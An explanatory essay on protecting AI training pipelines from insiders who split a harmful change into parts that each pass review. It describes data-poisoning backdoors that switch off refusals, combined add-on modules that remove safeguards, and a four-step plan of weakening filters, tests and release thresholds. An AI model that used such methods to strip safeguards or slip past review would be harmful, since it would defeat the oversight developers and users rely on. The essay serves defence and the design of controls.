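# Multi-party change control in AI training against insiders who split changes

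## What training pipelines, change control and insiders are

Multi-party change control is a rule that at least one other person must approve any change to the data, code or settings behind an AI model before it is made. Developers adopt it so that one dishonest employee cannot secretly damage a model. It can fail even when everyone follows it. Suppose a company spends four months training a new version of a chat model. During training, one engineer loosens a filter that was discarding useful medical text, another changes how much weight a set of practice conversations gets, and someone on the testing team retires a batch of slow, outdated tests. Each change has a stated reason and a second person's approval. The company releases the model, and within a week users find that it answers requests it should refuse. No approver saw more than one of the changes, and nobody was responsible for checking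 their combined effect.

A split change is a harmful alteration divided into parts that each look acceptable alone. In the example, one employee or several may have planned the whole change, or nobody may have planned it, because three careless edits would leave the same records.

### From raw text to a released model

A training pipeline is everything that turns a starting model into a released one, including the computing jobs and the tests. It begins with pre-training, in which the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet, and trains a network to predict what comes next. Outsiders can influence this stage because anyone can publish a web page. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which DeepSeek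 R1, a Chinese model, learned. They write that this text let users get round the model's refusals in 2025.

Before training, filters remove spam, duplicates and, with luck, planted material from the raw text. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that just 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on. Their models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Banerjee and Aarne estimate what this could mean for a model with five trillion parameters and a training set of 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of planted text, the attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens for that many to get through, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the training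 set. This estimate extrapolates from models of at most 13 billion parameters. It also makes the filter look better than a real one, because it ignores the good text that a real filter would discard. Employees maintain the filters, so an insider may be able to weaken one instead of evading it.

After pre-training, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse in post-training. They show it example conversations, some of which end in a refusal, and then have it produce its own answers, which people or other models score. The training program shifts the model toward answers that earn high scores, called rewards. The learned tendency to refuse is spread over billions of numbers in the model, so there is no line of code that a reviewer could guard to protect it.

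Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that an attacker would usually need inside access to corrupt it. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the internet, though this is a guess. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, describes a review that compared a representative sample of post-training data and rewards with the company's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should behave. The review found nothing that existing processes had missed, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent re-run also flagged nothing. These results are some evidence against crude tampering, but weaker evidence against split changes, whose parts could pass a sample check for the same reason that they pass ordinary review.

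Training code and settings determine how often the model trains on each dataset, how strongly each example changes it, how much each reward counts, and which saved model the run starts from. Many of these choices are single numbers in a configuration file.

During a run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Clumsy tampering with a checkpoint tends to show. Setting weights (the model's learned parameters) to zero leaves visible zeros, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, and adding random noise makes the model's measured error jump. Swapping in a different model is more worrying, so they recommend signing each checkpoint and comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. Hashes are of little use within a run, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed value to compare them with. An auditor also cannot simply repeat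 the run and look for a difference, because repeated training runs do not produce identical results.

Testers then evaluate the model by asking it set questions, trying to talk it out of its refusals, and sometimes examining its inner workings. They would immediately catch a model that had lost its refusals altogether, provided the tests still included the right questions, but they might well miss one that had lost them only under certain conditions. Banerjee and Aarne judge that testing a model by its answers alone is unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor.

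On release, the developer puts the model on its servers and adds protections around it. For its strongest models, Anthropic lists classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful use, and access controls that exempt trusted users from this screening. A safeguard may therefore be a disposition trained into the model or a mechanism added around it, and someone could try to remove either kind. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a specific set of weights. A company can use such a check to confirm that its servers are running the model it approved, but not to establish that the model deserved approval.

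### Integrity and secrecy

Information security has long distinguished confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret, from integrity, which means that nobody alters anything without permission. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model, while an insider who removes its safeguards breaches integrity without having to steal anything. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had too little attention. The research organization RAND has produced a framework for preventing the theft of weights, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering.

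Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filtering stages among separate teams so that no insider learns how all the filters work. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge of the pipeline, and therefore power, in a few people. It can also make split changes harder to catch, because the more a company divides up what people know, the fewer reviewers can see how one team's change affects another's.

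### The two-person rule, separation of duties and code review

The United States introduced the two-person rule for nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. It required two people to act at the same time to fire any nuclear weapon, which reduced the risk that a single deranged officer would set one off. The 2021 revision of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized persons at any operation with a nuclear weapon, not just firing, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must be able to "detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it.

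That condition also appears in computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *dual authorization* describes a system in which at least two authorized persons must be present and act, each able to notice a wrong procedure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) restricts who may serve on a two-person team. People with access to Sigma 14, a category of data on how someone might defeat a weapon's controls, may not join a team that could give them access to a weapon.

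Bookkeepers separately developed a related idea called separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person holds every permission needed to complete it. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve the payment, and somebody else checks the bank statement. Nobody has to watch a colleague work, because a theft requires collusion, which is secret cooperation between people whose independence the control relies on.

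In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that computers could use the same sort of protection. If a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, a single mistake or dishonest act is not enough to open it. Banks already used two keys for safe-deposit boxes. Computer scientists called the principle separation of privilege, and by the mid-1970s they were discussing files that could change only if two users agreed. Formal models of how to divide duties came later.

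Software teams use both ideas in routine code review. A programmer proposes a change, and a tool displays the lines that differ from the old version and blocks the change from the shared code until a colleague approves it. This is separation of duties because the author and the approver have different powers, and it is two-party review because the change takes effect only once both have agreed. Change control is the wider term for the rules and tools that govern who may alter a system, who must approve, and what record remains.

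A second person can check work on a warhead more easily than a change to AI training, though. A warhead technician follows explicit written directions, and a colleague alongside can see a wrong step as it happens. No manual specifies the correct mixture of training conversations for a chat model, and the effect of changing the mixture may not appear for weeks. An honest, attentive approver can still fall short of what the Department of Defense asks of a second person, because nothing on the screen looks incorrect.

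### Who the insiders are and what they might want

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the developer's systems who uses it against the organization's stated purposes. Banerjee and Aarne name employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service, motivated by ideology or holding a personal grievance. They judge insider attacks to be moderately likely, though less likely than attacks by states, and acknowledge that the two overlap. These kinds of insider probably behave differently. A recruit may be patient and have outside help, while an aggrieved employee may act alone and in a hurry. An ideologically motivated insider may find colleagues who share the cause and will collude without a bribe.

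Any of these insiders may be senior or junior. Executives can often override the controls, while junior engineers work directly with the data and the training code and attract less notice. Anthropic also counts AI systems among the insiders whose behavior it wants to monitor. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers cases with a foreign government behind them. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether that act covers an authorized employee who corrupts a model.

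A hostile state might want safeguards removed because it could use a model that helps with break-ins or weapons. An employee who regards refusals as censorship may believe that removing them helps the public. Ordinary criminals have less reason to remove safeguards, since ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the political motive in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work. AI systems that could replace those people, and that obeyed one leader, would remove that dependence. The obedience might be open. In one of the report's scenarios, some engineers want ethical limits on a model that will replace senior staff, but managers reply that the limits would hurt productivity. The company ends up with a model that will do anything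 legal, including work that later makes a coup possible. A secretly loyal model, by contrast, appears to serve the law and the public while it advances the interests of one person or a small group.

Forethought recommends that AI systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. An insider who plans to insert them therefore has a reason to remove that refusal first. Forethought is describing a future danger from systems far more capable than those of 2025, and Banerjee and Aarne agree that current models cannot yet scheme on behalf of someone they are secretly loyal to. But a model that has merely stopped refusing requests is already useful to insiders with smaller ambitions.

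### From users and requests to employees and changes

Companies that sell access to AI models face a version of the split-change problem with their customers. A user might ask, on three different days, for a notice in the style of a bank, a web form with a field for card numbers, and a gentle message telling an elderly customer that her savings are at risk. Bank staff might want any one of these, but together on one account they look like preparation for fraud. Account-level aggregation means judging a user's requests together to recognize a harmful task spread across many of them.

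Some monitoring covers more than one account, since a careful fraudster can open several. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants a system that investigates patterns of misuse across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyber attacks on some of its products. By the same date, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. Its stated concerns include insiders manipulating model training. Both were still targets in October 2026.

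Anthropic lists the two goals separately and does not derive one from the other. The idea to test is that they are alike, with employees in place of users and changes in place of requests. Under linked review, a reviewer would judge the looser filter, the reweighted conversations and the retired tests from the opening example together, even though different people made and approved them at different times. Insiders who collude correspond to the fraudster with several accounts. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, since few customers have any honest reason to assemble a fraud, whereas developers pay their engineers to alter the model.

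## How a harmful change can be divided into steps that each pass review

An approver usually judges whether a single edit is acceptable given how everything else works today. Several approvers can each judge correctly and still let through a combination that none of them would have accepted. For example, suppose a shop has a locked stockroom and a guard at the entrance. One manager might agree to leave the stockroom unlocked because the guard is there, while another agrees to cut the guard's hours because the stockroom is locked.

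### Four changes with ordinary reasons

Something similar could happen in a training pipeline over a few months.

| Change | Ordinary reason | What the approver is counting on |
|---|---|---|
| A data team relaxes a filter | It discards too much useful text | Safety tests will reveal any harm |
| Another team adds a dataset | Customers want better answers in that field | The filter will remove bad examples |
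| Testers shorten a safety test | It costs too much to run | The data teams have screened what goes in |
| A manager moves the release threshold, the score a model must reach | The shorter test gives noisier scores | The model has done well on everything else |

Suppose the new dataset contains examples that weaken the model's refusals. Each approver relied on a protection that another change removed. The old filter would have caught many of these examples, the full test would probably have shown the damage, and the old threshold would have stopped the release.

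The reasons given for the changes may all be true, so demanding better ones would not have helped much. The test is expensive, and shortening it does make the scores noisier. By the time the threshold change comes up for approval, the other three changes are standard practice. The approver compares the proposal with last week's pipeline, and nobody checks it against the pipeline of four months ago, which someone may have examined as a whole.

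### One insider, several insiders, or one with honest helpers

A lone insider could make all four changes over a long period. This version is the easiest to reconstruct afterwards, because the same name is on every change. It is hard to carry out in a company that divides permissions, because few people can alter all of the data, tests and release rules. An employee who moves between teams might still make the changes one job at a time, and a busy engineer's four harmful changes could be hidden among hundreds of good ones.

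Colluding insiders can divide the parts of a harmful change among themselves so that no single person's history looks odd. They can also approve each other's work, so the records show two names for each change even though no independent person has reviewed it. Each extra recruit adds risk for the group, because that person might refuse or confess, and the members have to communicate with each other.

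Third, an insider could get honest colleagues to make most of the changes. He might complain about the cost of testing, or pass on a customer's request for the new dataset, and leave someone else to write the proposal. That colleague believes in the change and will defend it sincerely. An investigator would find no secret messages or payments between them, because the colleague didn't know about the plan. Investigators would need to know who suggested each change, which a company may record less carefully than who wrote and approved it.

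### The arithmetic of splitting

Some invented numbers show how much splitting could help. Suppose reviewers catch a harmful change 90 percent of the time when they see it whole. An insider divides it into four parts, and reviewers catch each part only 5 percent of the time. If the four reviews are independent, all four parts pass with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 percent. The chance that someone catches at least one part is therefore

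1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 percent.

Suppose reviewers would catch a harmful change 90 percent of the time if they saw it whole, but an insider splits it into four parts that they each catch only 5 percent of the time. If the reviews are independent, the insider's chance of getting everything through rises from 10 percent to more than 80 percent. Without independence, the chance of catching at least one part is still low. It is 5 percent if reviewers catch the parts only on the same occasions, and at most 20 percent, if their catches never coincide. To get back to 90 percent with independent reviews of the parts alone, reviewers would have to catch each part about 44 percent of the time.

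Even 18.5 percent overstates the chance of exposing the plan, because catching one part reveals it only if someone links that part to the rest. A reviewer who objects to the shortened test will probably ask for a few questions back and move on, and the insider can apologize and try again next month. If one in four such catches led someone to look for related changes, the chance of exposing the plan would be about 5 percent. Reviewers also reject plenty of harmless work. If they reject harmless changes at the same 5 percent rate as harmful ones, a rejection is no evidence that the author intends harm.

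The 5 percent is an assumption, and it might be far too low for a clumsy split. An insider cannot divide every harmful change into parts that all look innocent, because some parts would still be obviously harmful on their own.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Software developers have already faced an attack of this kind, on xz Utils, a compression package included in many Linux systems. In March 2024, users learned that recent versions contained a backdoor into OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to computers remotely. Anyone with the right key could have run commands on an affected machine.

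*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, then sent more. Other accounts, probably fakes, complained that Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project, was too slow and should hand over some control. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly.

The parts of the backdoor arrived separately. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen proposed a speed improvement that later gave the backdoor a place to attach. Collin reworked the code and Tan merged it. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, could not establish whether Jansen's proposal was honest, although Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt the compromised release.

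In February 2024 Tan hid the harmful program inside test files. Developers test compression software on odd and damaged files, and the project's notes had long explained that many of these had no readable source code. Tan put the script that switched the backdoor on only in the release package, the bundle that Linux distributors download, so a reviewer who read every line in the project's shared repository would not have seen it. Release packages routinely contain files that are not in the repository, so the script did not stand out.

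Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, or saved changes to the code, and report that only eight were malicious. Most of Tan's work was on documentation and translations. Collin later reviewed Tan's commits, marked nearly all of them as fine, and published his notes on Tukaani, the project's website. He also found that he had unwittingly helped by mentioning a technical setting to Tan, which provided "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code."

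Another of Tan's changes disabled a check for a security feature by adding a single stray dot. The project's records list Collin as its committer. He reported no sign of forged entries in his notes, so he probably looked at the line and missed the dot. Investigators also disagree on when the attack itself began. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to January 2024, when Collin also saw preparations, while the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the start of the attack to February.

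In early March people noticed a memory-checking tool reporting errors at the exact point where the backdoor started up, but they did not yet understand the cause. Tan published an irrelevant fix, then quietly replaced the test files and said the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor on March 28 while investigating why logins were using so much processor time. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but no stable release, and Przymus and Durieux know of nobody who used it.

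The case is weaker evidence against two-party review than it looks, because Tan built the release packages alone and no second person approved the piece that activated the backdoor. A company could add that check by having someone else build each package and compare it with the reviewed source. The speed improvement and the stray dot are more worrying for a company that already requires approvals, because an honest expert apparently handled both and let them through.

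### Juniper's ScreenOS

Juniper Networks sold devices that encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015 it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, that could let an attacker decrypt the traffic. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues compared successive versions of the software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and traced most of the weakness to a release from 2008.

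Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. The 2008 release introduced a generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency had designed. Dual EC uses a fixed value, Q, and anyone who knows a secret number related to Q can predict all later output from one long enough sample. Juniper said its use of Dual EC was safe because a second, older generator processed the output before anyone outside could see it.

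Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, list five changes that arrived together:

- Dual EC began supplying the older generator's starting values.
- ScreenOS fetched new starting values on every call, where it had previously done so every 10,000 calls.
- Two routines began sharing a loop counter and a storage area. As a side effect, the older generator never ran, and raw Dual EC output went out in its place.
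- A random value that each device sends openly at the start of a connection grew from 20 bytes to 32.
- Devices began preparing these values in advance, usually before they generated the matching secret keys.

The attack needed the first four changes. The last made it more convenient, since an eavesdropper could often work from a single recorded connection.

The longer random value looks especially innocent. To carry out the attack, an eavesdropper must guess the part of a 32-byte number that the device does not reveal. The new 32-byte value contained 30 bytes of such a number, which left 2¹⁶ possibilities, or about 65,000. With only 20 bytes visible, there would have been 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, far too many for any computer to try. A reviewer who saw only the change in length would have had no reason to connect it to a loop counter in another part of the system.

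In 2012 an intruder needed only to replace Q with a value of their own and change the expected answer in the generator's built-in test so that the test still passed. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years. The output looked as random as before, so measuring it would not have revealed the switch.

An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS without noticing that the older generator never ran. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in the routine read it and still missed the shared counter. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that cryptographic code must be "locally auditable", meaning that a reader can understand what a part does by examining it alone. Approving any system part by part depends on this condition, and much of a training pipeline cannot meet it. A dataset's effect depends on what else the model learns from and how strongly each example counts,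 so a reviewer cannot work out that effect by reading the dataset alone.

Nobody outside Juniper can say whether the 2008 changes were part of a plan. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made them, and the 2016 analysis attributes the weakness to a mixture of deliberate design decisions, accidents and oversights. Juniper declined to explain further. The case shows that ordinary-looking changes can combine into a serious weakness, but not that anyone split a harmful change on purpose. Approvers in 2008 would have faced the same five changes whether or not they were planned. The researchers found the changes by comparing the whole 2008 release with the previous version, and a company can make the same comparison before it ships a release.

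### Small parts in a model

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that two add-on modules, each safe when tested alone, removed refusals when combined, in three openly available models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. This is a serious problem for anyone running a public library of such modules, because 10,000 modules make about 50 million possible pairs to test. A developer has an easier task, since it knows which combination it intends to release and can test that one.

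Training data poses a related problem, because a harmful contribution can be very small. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents are enough to implant a backdoor. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which becomes an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models of different sizes from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

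One hundred planted documents did not create a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors that turn off a model's refusals instead of making it produce gibberish. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests,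 and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training, or whether more complicated behavior needs more examples. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch. They also did not try to remove all refusals without a trigger, which the four-part example would do.

The results still show a weakness in relying on a size limit for each contributor. Suppose each employee may add up to 0.1 percent of a training set without extra review. In a set of 10 million documents, that allows 10,000 documents per person, 40 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The allowance grows with the dataset while the number needed hardly changes, so the limit protects less as models and their training sets get bigger.

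A limit of 100 documents per submission would stop an insider from adding 250 documents at once, but the insider could still add them in three submissions, or three colluders could each submit a share. Under the same limit, honest employees could add almost no useful datasets. Spot checks are also unreliable when there are few poisoned documents, which, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, get harder to find by sampling as the dataset grows. A size limit might work better against behaviors that take thousands of examples to teach, but a company would need to know which behaviors those are.

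### What can go wrong for the insider

Splitting a change is probably harder than these examples suggest. The insider may need every part to work, while reviewers need to catch only one and link it to the others. If each of four parts independently has an 80 percent chance (another invented figure) of passing review and still being in place at release, all four will be in place only about 41 percent of the time. Honest colleagues can spoil the plan without suspecting anything, for example by tightening the filter again or replacing the new dataset with a better one.

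That nearly happened to the xz attacker. The backdoor reached OpenSSH through systemd, a Linux component that loaded part of xz. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed that systemd stop loading it, as part of a general effort to reduce systemd's dependencies. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, this would apparently have defeated the attack, and the systemd developers accepted it five days later. Tan, who was already dealing with the memory errors, rushed out a second compromised release on March 9, two weeks after the first, and each repair added another change that somebody might question.

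An insider at an AI company would also have to deal with the noise in training. A software attacker can run the finished program and see whether the backdoor works. An insider would need something like a trial training run to learn whether four changes to a pipeline have the intended effect, and that would take computing time and leave records. Even a successful trial would not guarantee the same result in the actual training run, since repeated runs come out differently.

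Later training may also undo an insider's change. Souly and colleagues gave one model a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had implanted it. They describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. Defenders therefore have reason to look harder at late changes to post-training data, because less training follows that could remove their effects.

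The harm can also depend on the exact combination of parts. When Ding paired either harmful module with an unrelated one, the model largely continued to refuse. An insider's plan that needs particular parts to work together could therefore fail when a colleague changes a related part.

Splitting a harmful change into steps does not hide its effect on the model from testers. To get past them, the insider must either make the effect appear only in response to a trigger or weaken the tests as well. In the four-part example, two of the changes exist only to get the model past its tests. Changes to safety tests and release thresholds are probably much rarer than changes to data, and few of them are urgent, so a company can treat them with more suspicion.

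## Putting data, code and training runs under separate approval

An insider who can make a change alone has no need to split it. A company therefore has to start by closing the routes that let one person make a change alone, and at least two AI companies are publicly known to have left such a route open.

### Changes that one person made

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. xAI blamed an employee and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), wrote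 that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes".

xAI already had a review rule, but it promised extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that the old rule had depended on people choosing to follow it. In an earlier edit, in February 2025, an employee had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder said at the time that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

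The May edit was easy to notice because Grok's public replies kept repeating nearly the same points, whatever the question. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tried it with a photo from a dog show, concluded that someone had written the answer in by hand. A less obvious edit might have lasted much longer. All of this rests on xAI's own account, and the company did not reply to reporters' emails.

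In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern from its advertising technology team. The company accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a translation of its statement in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported the case under a headline that put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance denied that the damage was above that figure and, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, also denied any effect on its large language models or commercial operations.

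Tech.co notes that few details are available, so outsiders cannot tell which control would have stopped the intern. The case suggests that a junior employee with ordinary access could damage other people's training jobs. If ByteDance's account is right, some barrier limited the damage to one research project.

### Listing what can alter a safeguard

The first step is to list every change that could affect how the model refuses, limits or reports harmful use. *Development-time threats*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, gives part of this list for AI agents: system prompts, human-feedback datasets, reward functions and agent configuration. It recommends keeping these under version control and having different people write, review and deploy them. The table below also covers the rest of the pipeline. It lists approvers only by role, because ensuring that colluders cannot supply the approvers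 is a separate problem.

| Change | Who proposes | Who approves | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | Data team | Data reviewer from another team | Source, hash, the sample that the reviewer read, the model that wrote any synthetic text |
| Data filters | Filter engineers | Data reviewer and a safety tester | What the old and new versions discard from the same text |
| Reward definitions | Post-training team | Safety researcher | Old and new scores for a fixed set of answers |
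| Training code | Engineer | Second engineer who knows that code | Final revision and both names |
| Settings | Planner of the run | Launch approver | Every value that differs from the approved reference |
| Starting checkpoint | Planner of the run | Launch approver | Hash, and the manifest of the run that produced it |
| Evaluation sets | Testing team | Safety lead from another team | Questions removed, and how past models scored on them |
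| Release thresholds | Release manager | Safety lead and head of testing | Old and new values, and which past models would pass only the new one |
| System prompts, and the code that assembles them | Product team | Safety reviewer | The complete prompt as the model receives it |
| Approval rules | Security team | Two people who neither launch runs nor report to someone who does | Old and new rules, and past changes that the new rule would have let through |

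The system prompt row includes the code that assembles the prompt because of a second Grok failure, in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code elsewhere in the system had pulled in old instructions the company no longer meant to use. They stayed live for 16 hours. Nothing in the explanation suggests that an insider was responsible. But the failure came less than two months after xAI had promised tighter checks on prompt edits, and someone who reviewed only the current prompt file could have missed the update.

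A training pipeline should have no exceptions to its approval rules for "minor" settings or small datasets. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines that the software industry wrote by consensus, shows how attackers can exploit such exceptions. In its example, a company requires two reviewers for every change except documentation, which it identifies by file extension. An attacker names a malicious program help.md, and the rules allow it in without a second reviewer. SLSA recommends removing such exceptions.

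Anyone who can edit the list of approved versions can approve anything. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, written for an earlier version of the guidelines, describes an attacker who changes the record of what a checking program should accept and then submits something that matches the new record. It recommends two-party review for changes to that record. Changes to an AI company's list of approved hashes should require the same review.

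### Two-party review of code

Separate approval is probably easiest to enforce for training code, because software companies already have a standard for it. SLSA version 1.2 has a part called *Source* that covers writing and storing code. At the highest of its four levels, Source Level 4, two or more trusted persons must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch, a line of development that the organization has chosen to guard. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The two can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author isn't a trusted person.

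Level 4 has further conditions:

- Approval applies to the final revision. If the author alters the proposal during review, the reviewers must look at the alteration too.
- Approval applies to one context, such as a particular branch of a particular repository. Moving reviewed code somewhere else requires another review, apart from well-understood automatic steps such as creating a release branch.
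- The system must show reviewers clearly what will result if they accept.
- An organization may give a trusted robot a standing exception, so that, for example, a program that updates outside software components can do so without two reviewers. No single person may be able to control the robot's identity or its code.

The robot exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. In its list of threats, SLSA describes an attacker who takes over a robot that can submit changes alone, and recommends two human reviewers even for changes that robots write. An AI company might have a program that refreshes a dataset every night from customer feedback. If an insider can influence the feedback, the program will add his examples to the dataset without a second person's approval. The company would do better not to use the exception for anything that reaches a production run.

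SLSA also covers an attack in which one revision adds harmful code and a later one removes it, so that a reviewer who looks only at the net change misses it. SLSA requires each revision to go through the full process. The same attack could work on training data. If someone added a batch of examples on Monday and deleted it on Thursday, a run started on Wednesday would have trained on it, but comparing the datasets from before Monday and after Thursday would show no difference.

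SLSA's developers call two-party review their strongest control against many attacks on source code, but they acknowledge that it is controversial, even for ordinary software, because a project with a single maintainer can hardly adopt it. They put it at the top level for that reason. To reduce the burden, they suggest that reviewers concentrate on security and leave variable names alone. That advice is harder to follow in a training pipeline, because a number that sets how often a dataset appears is a performance setting and possibly a safety setting as well.

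SLSA says it does not currently address two trusted people who collude, a harmful change that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves without reading. It suggests countering collusion by adding reviewers or choosing more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns.

Level 4 leaves another gap for split changes because it certifies revisions of one repository. In the four-part example, the filter, the safety test and the release threshold might be in three repositories, each at Level 4, and every revision would be correctly certified. The new dataset might be in a data store outside any repository, and an engineer might type the run's settings into a launch command. SLSA has a similar gap for software components, because a program's level is independent of the levels of the components it uses and no single level covers both. A company that adopts Level 4 in October also makes no claim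 about what entered the code before then.

### Approving data separately from training runs

The second step is to keep the person who approves a dataset from also approving the run that uses it. The data approver decides whether the examples are what their owner claims and suitable for some use, while the launch approver decides whether a particular run should use them in the proposed proportion, with the proposed filter and starting model. One person with both powers could approve a harmful dataset and train on it before anyone else had a reason to look.

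OWASP recommends separate environments for preparing data and for training, each open only to people who need it. Some engineers need to read the data but have no reason to change it. The training environment can take in only approved copies, which nobody can edit there. An engineer who finds a mistake has to send the data back, which is inconvenient when the mistake is small.

A data approver should see where the examples came from, who requested them, who wrote the proposal, and how many examples of each kind there are. The approver should also read a random sample and a second sample of examples that barely passed the filter, where harmful material is more likely.

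Anyone approving synthetic text needs to know which model wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that is unrelated to the trait but was written by another model that has it. This works only when both models come from the same base model. A reviewer could read every line of such text and find nothing wrong, but a record of its origin would at least show that the danger exists.

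In Phantom Transfer, an attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what behavior it would produce, but the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. A data approver therefore cannot certify that a dataset is harmless. Approval establishes where the data came from and who vouched for it, which gives investigators a place to start. A launch approver who assumes approved data is safe repeats the mistake in the four-part example.

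Filters can be tested more directly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting examples that a filter should catch and checking whether it does. If the old filter caught 96 of 100 planted examples and the relaxed version catches 71, the approver has better evidence than the engineer's assurance that the change is small. The filter engineers should not know which examples are planted, because one of them could then adjust the filter to catch those and little else.

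### The run manifest

The third step joins the separate approvals. A run manifest is a signed list of the exact data, code, settings and starting model that a training run may use. It could work like this:

1. The engineer who plans the run lists every item it needs.
2. The launcher, which is the program that starts jobs on the company's computers, calculates a hash for each item from the stored files. It does not rely on hashes that the engineer supplies.
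3. The launcher looks up each hash in the register of approved versions, and refuses to start the job if any is missing.
4. It compares the whole list with the approved reference, the last state of the pipeline that someone reviewed as a whole, and shows the launch approver every difference.
5. If the approver agrees, the launcher signs the manifest and starts the job with those files.
6. It attaches the manifest's hash to every checkpoint that the job saves, so that anyone can later trace a model back to its ingredients.

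The design borrows from the part of SLSA that covers building software. There, a program checks a package's build record against a set of expectations. It rejects a package built from an experimental branch or with an unexpected option, even if the builder used the right machine and source code.

Here is a manifest for the four-part example, with invented figures. The last two rows are not inputs to the training job.

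| Item | Approved reference | Proposed run |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 datasets | The same 12, plus 60,000 new conversations |
| Filter | Discards anything with a risk score above 0.5 | Discards anything above 0.8 |
| Training code | Revision 310 | Revision 310 |
| Settings | Original mixture | New conversations make up 3 percent of training |
| Starting model | Checkpoint 41 | Checkpoint 41 |
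| Safety test | 2,000 questions | 400 questions |
| Release threshold | Model must refuse at least 98 percent | Model must refuse at least 95 percent |

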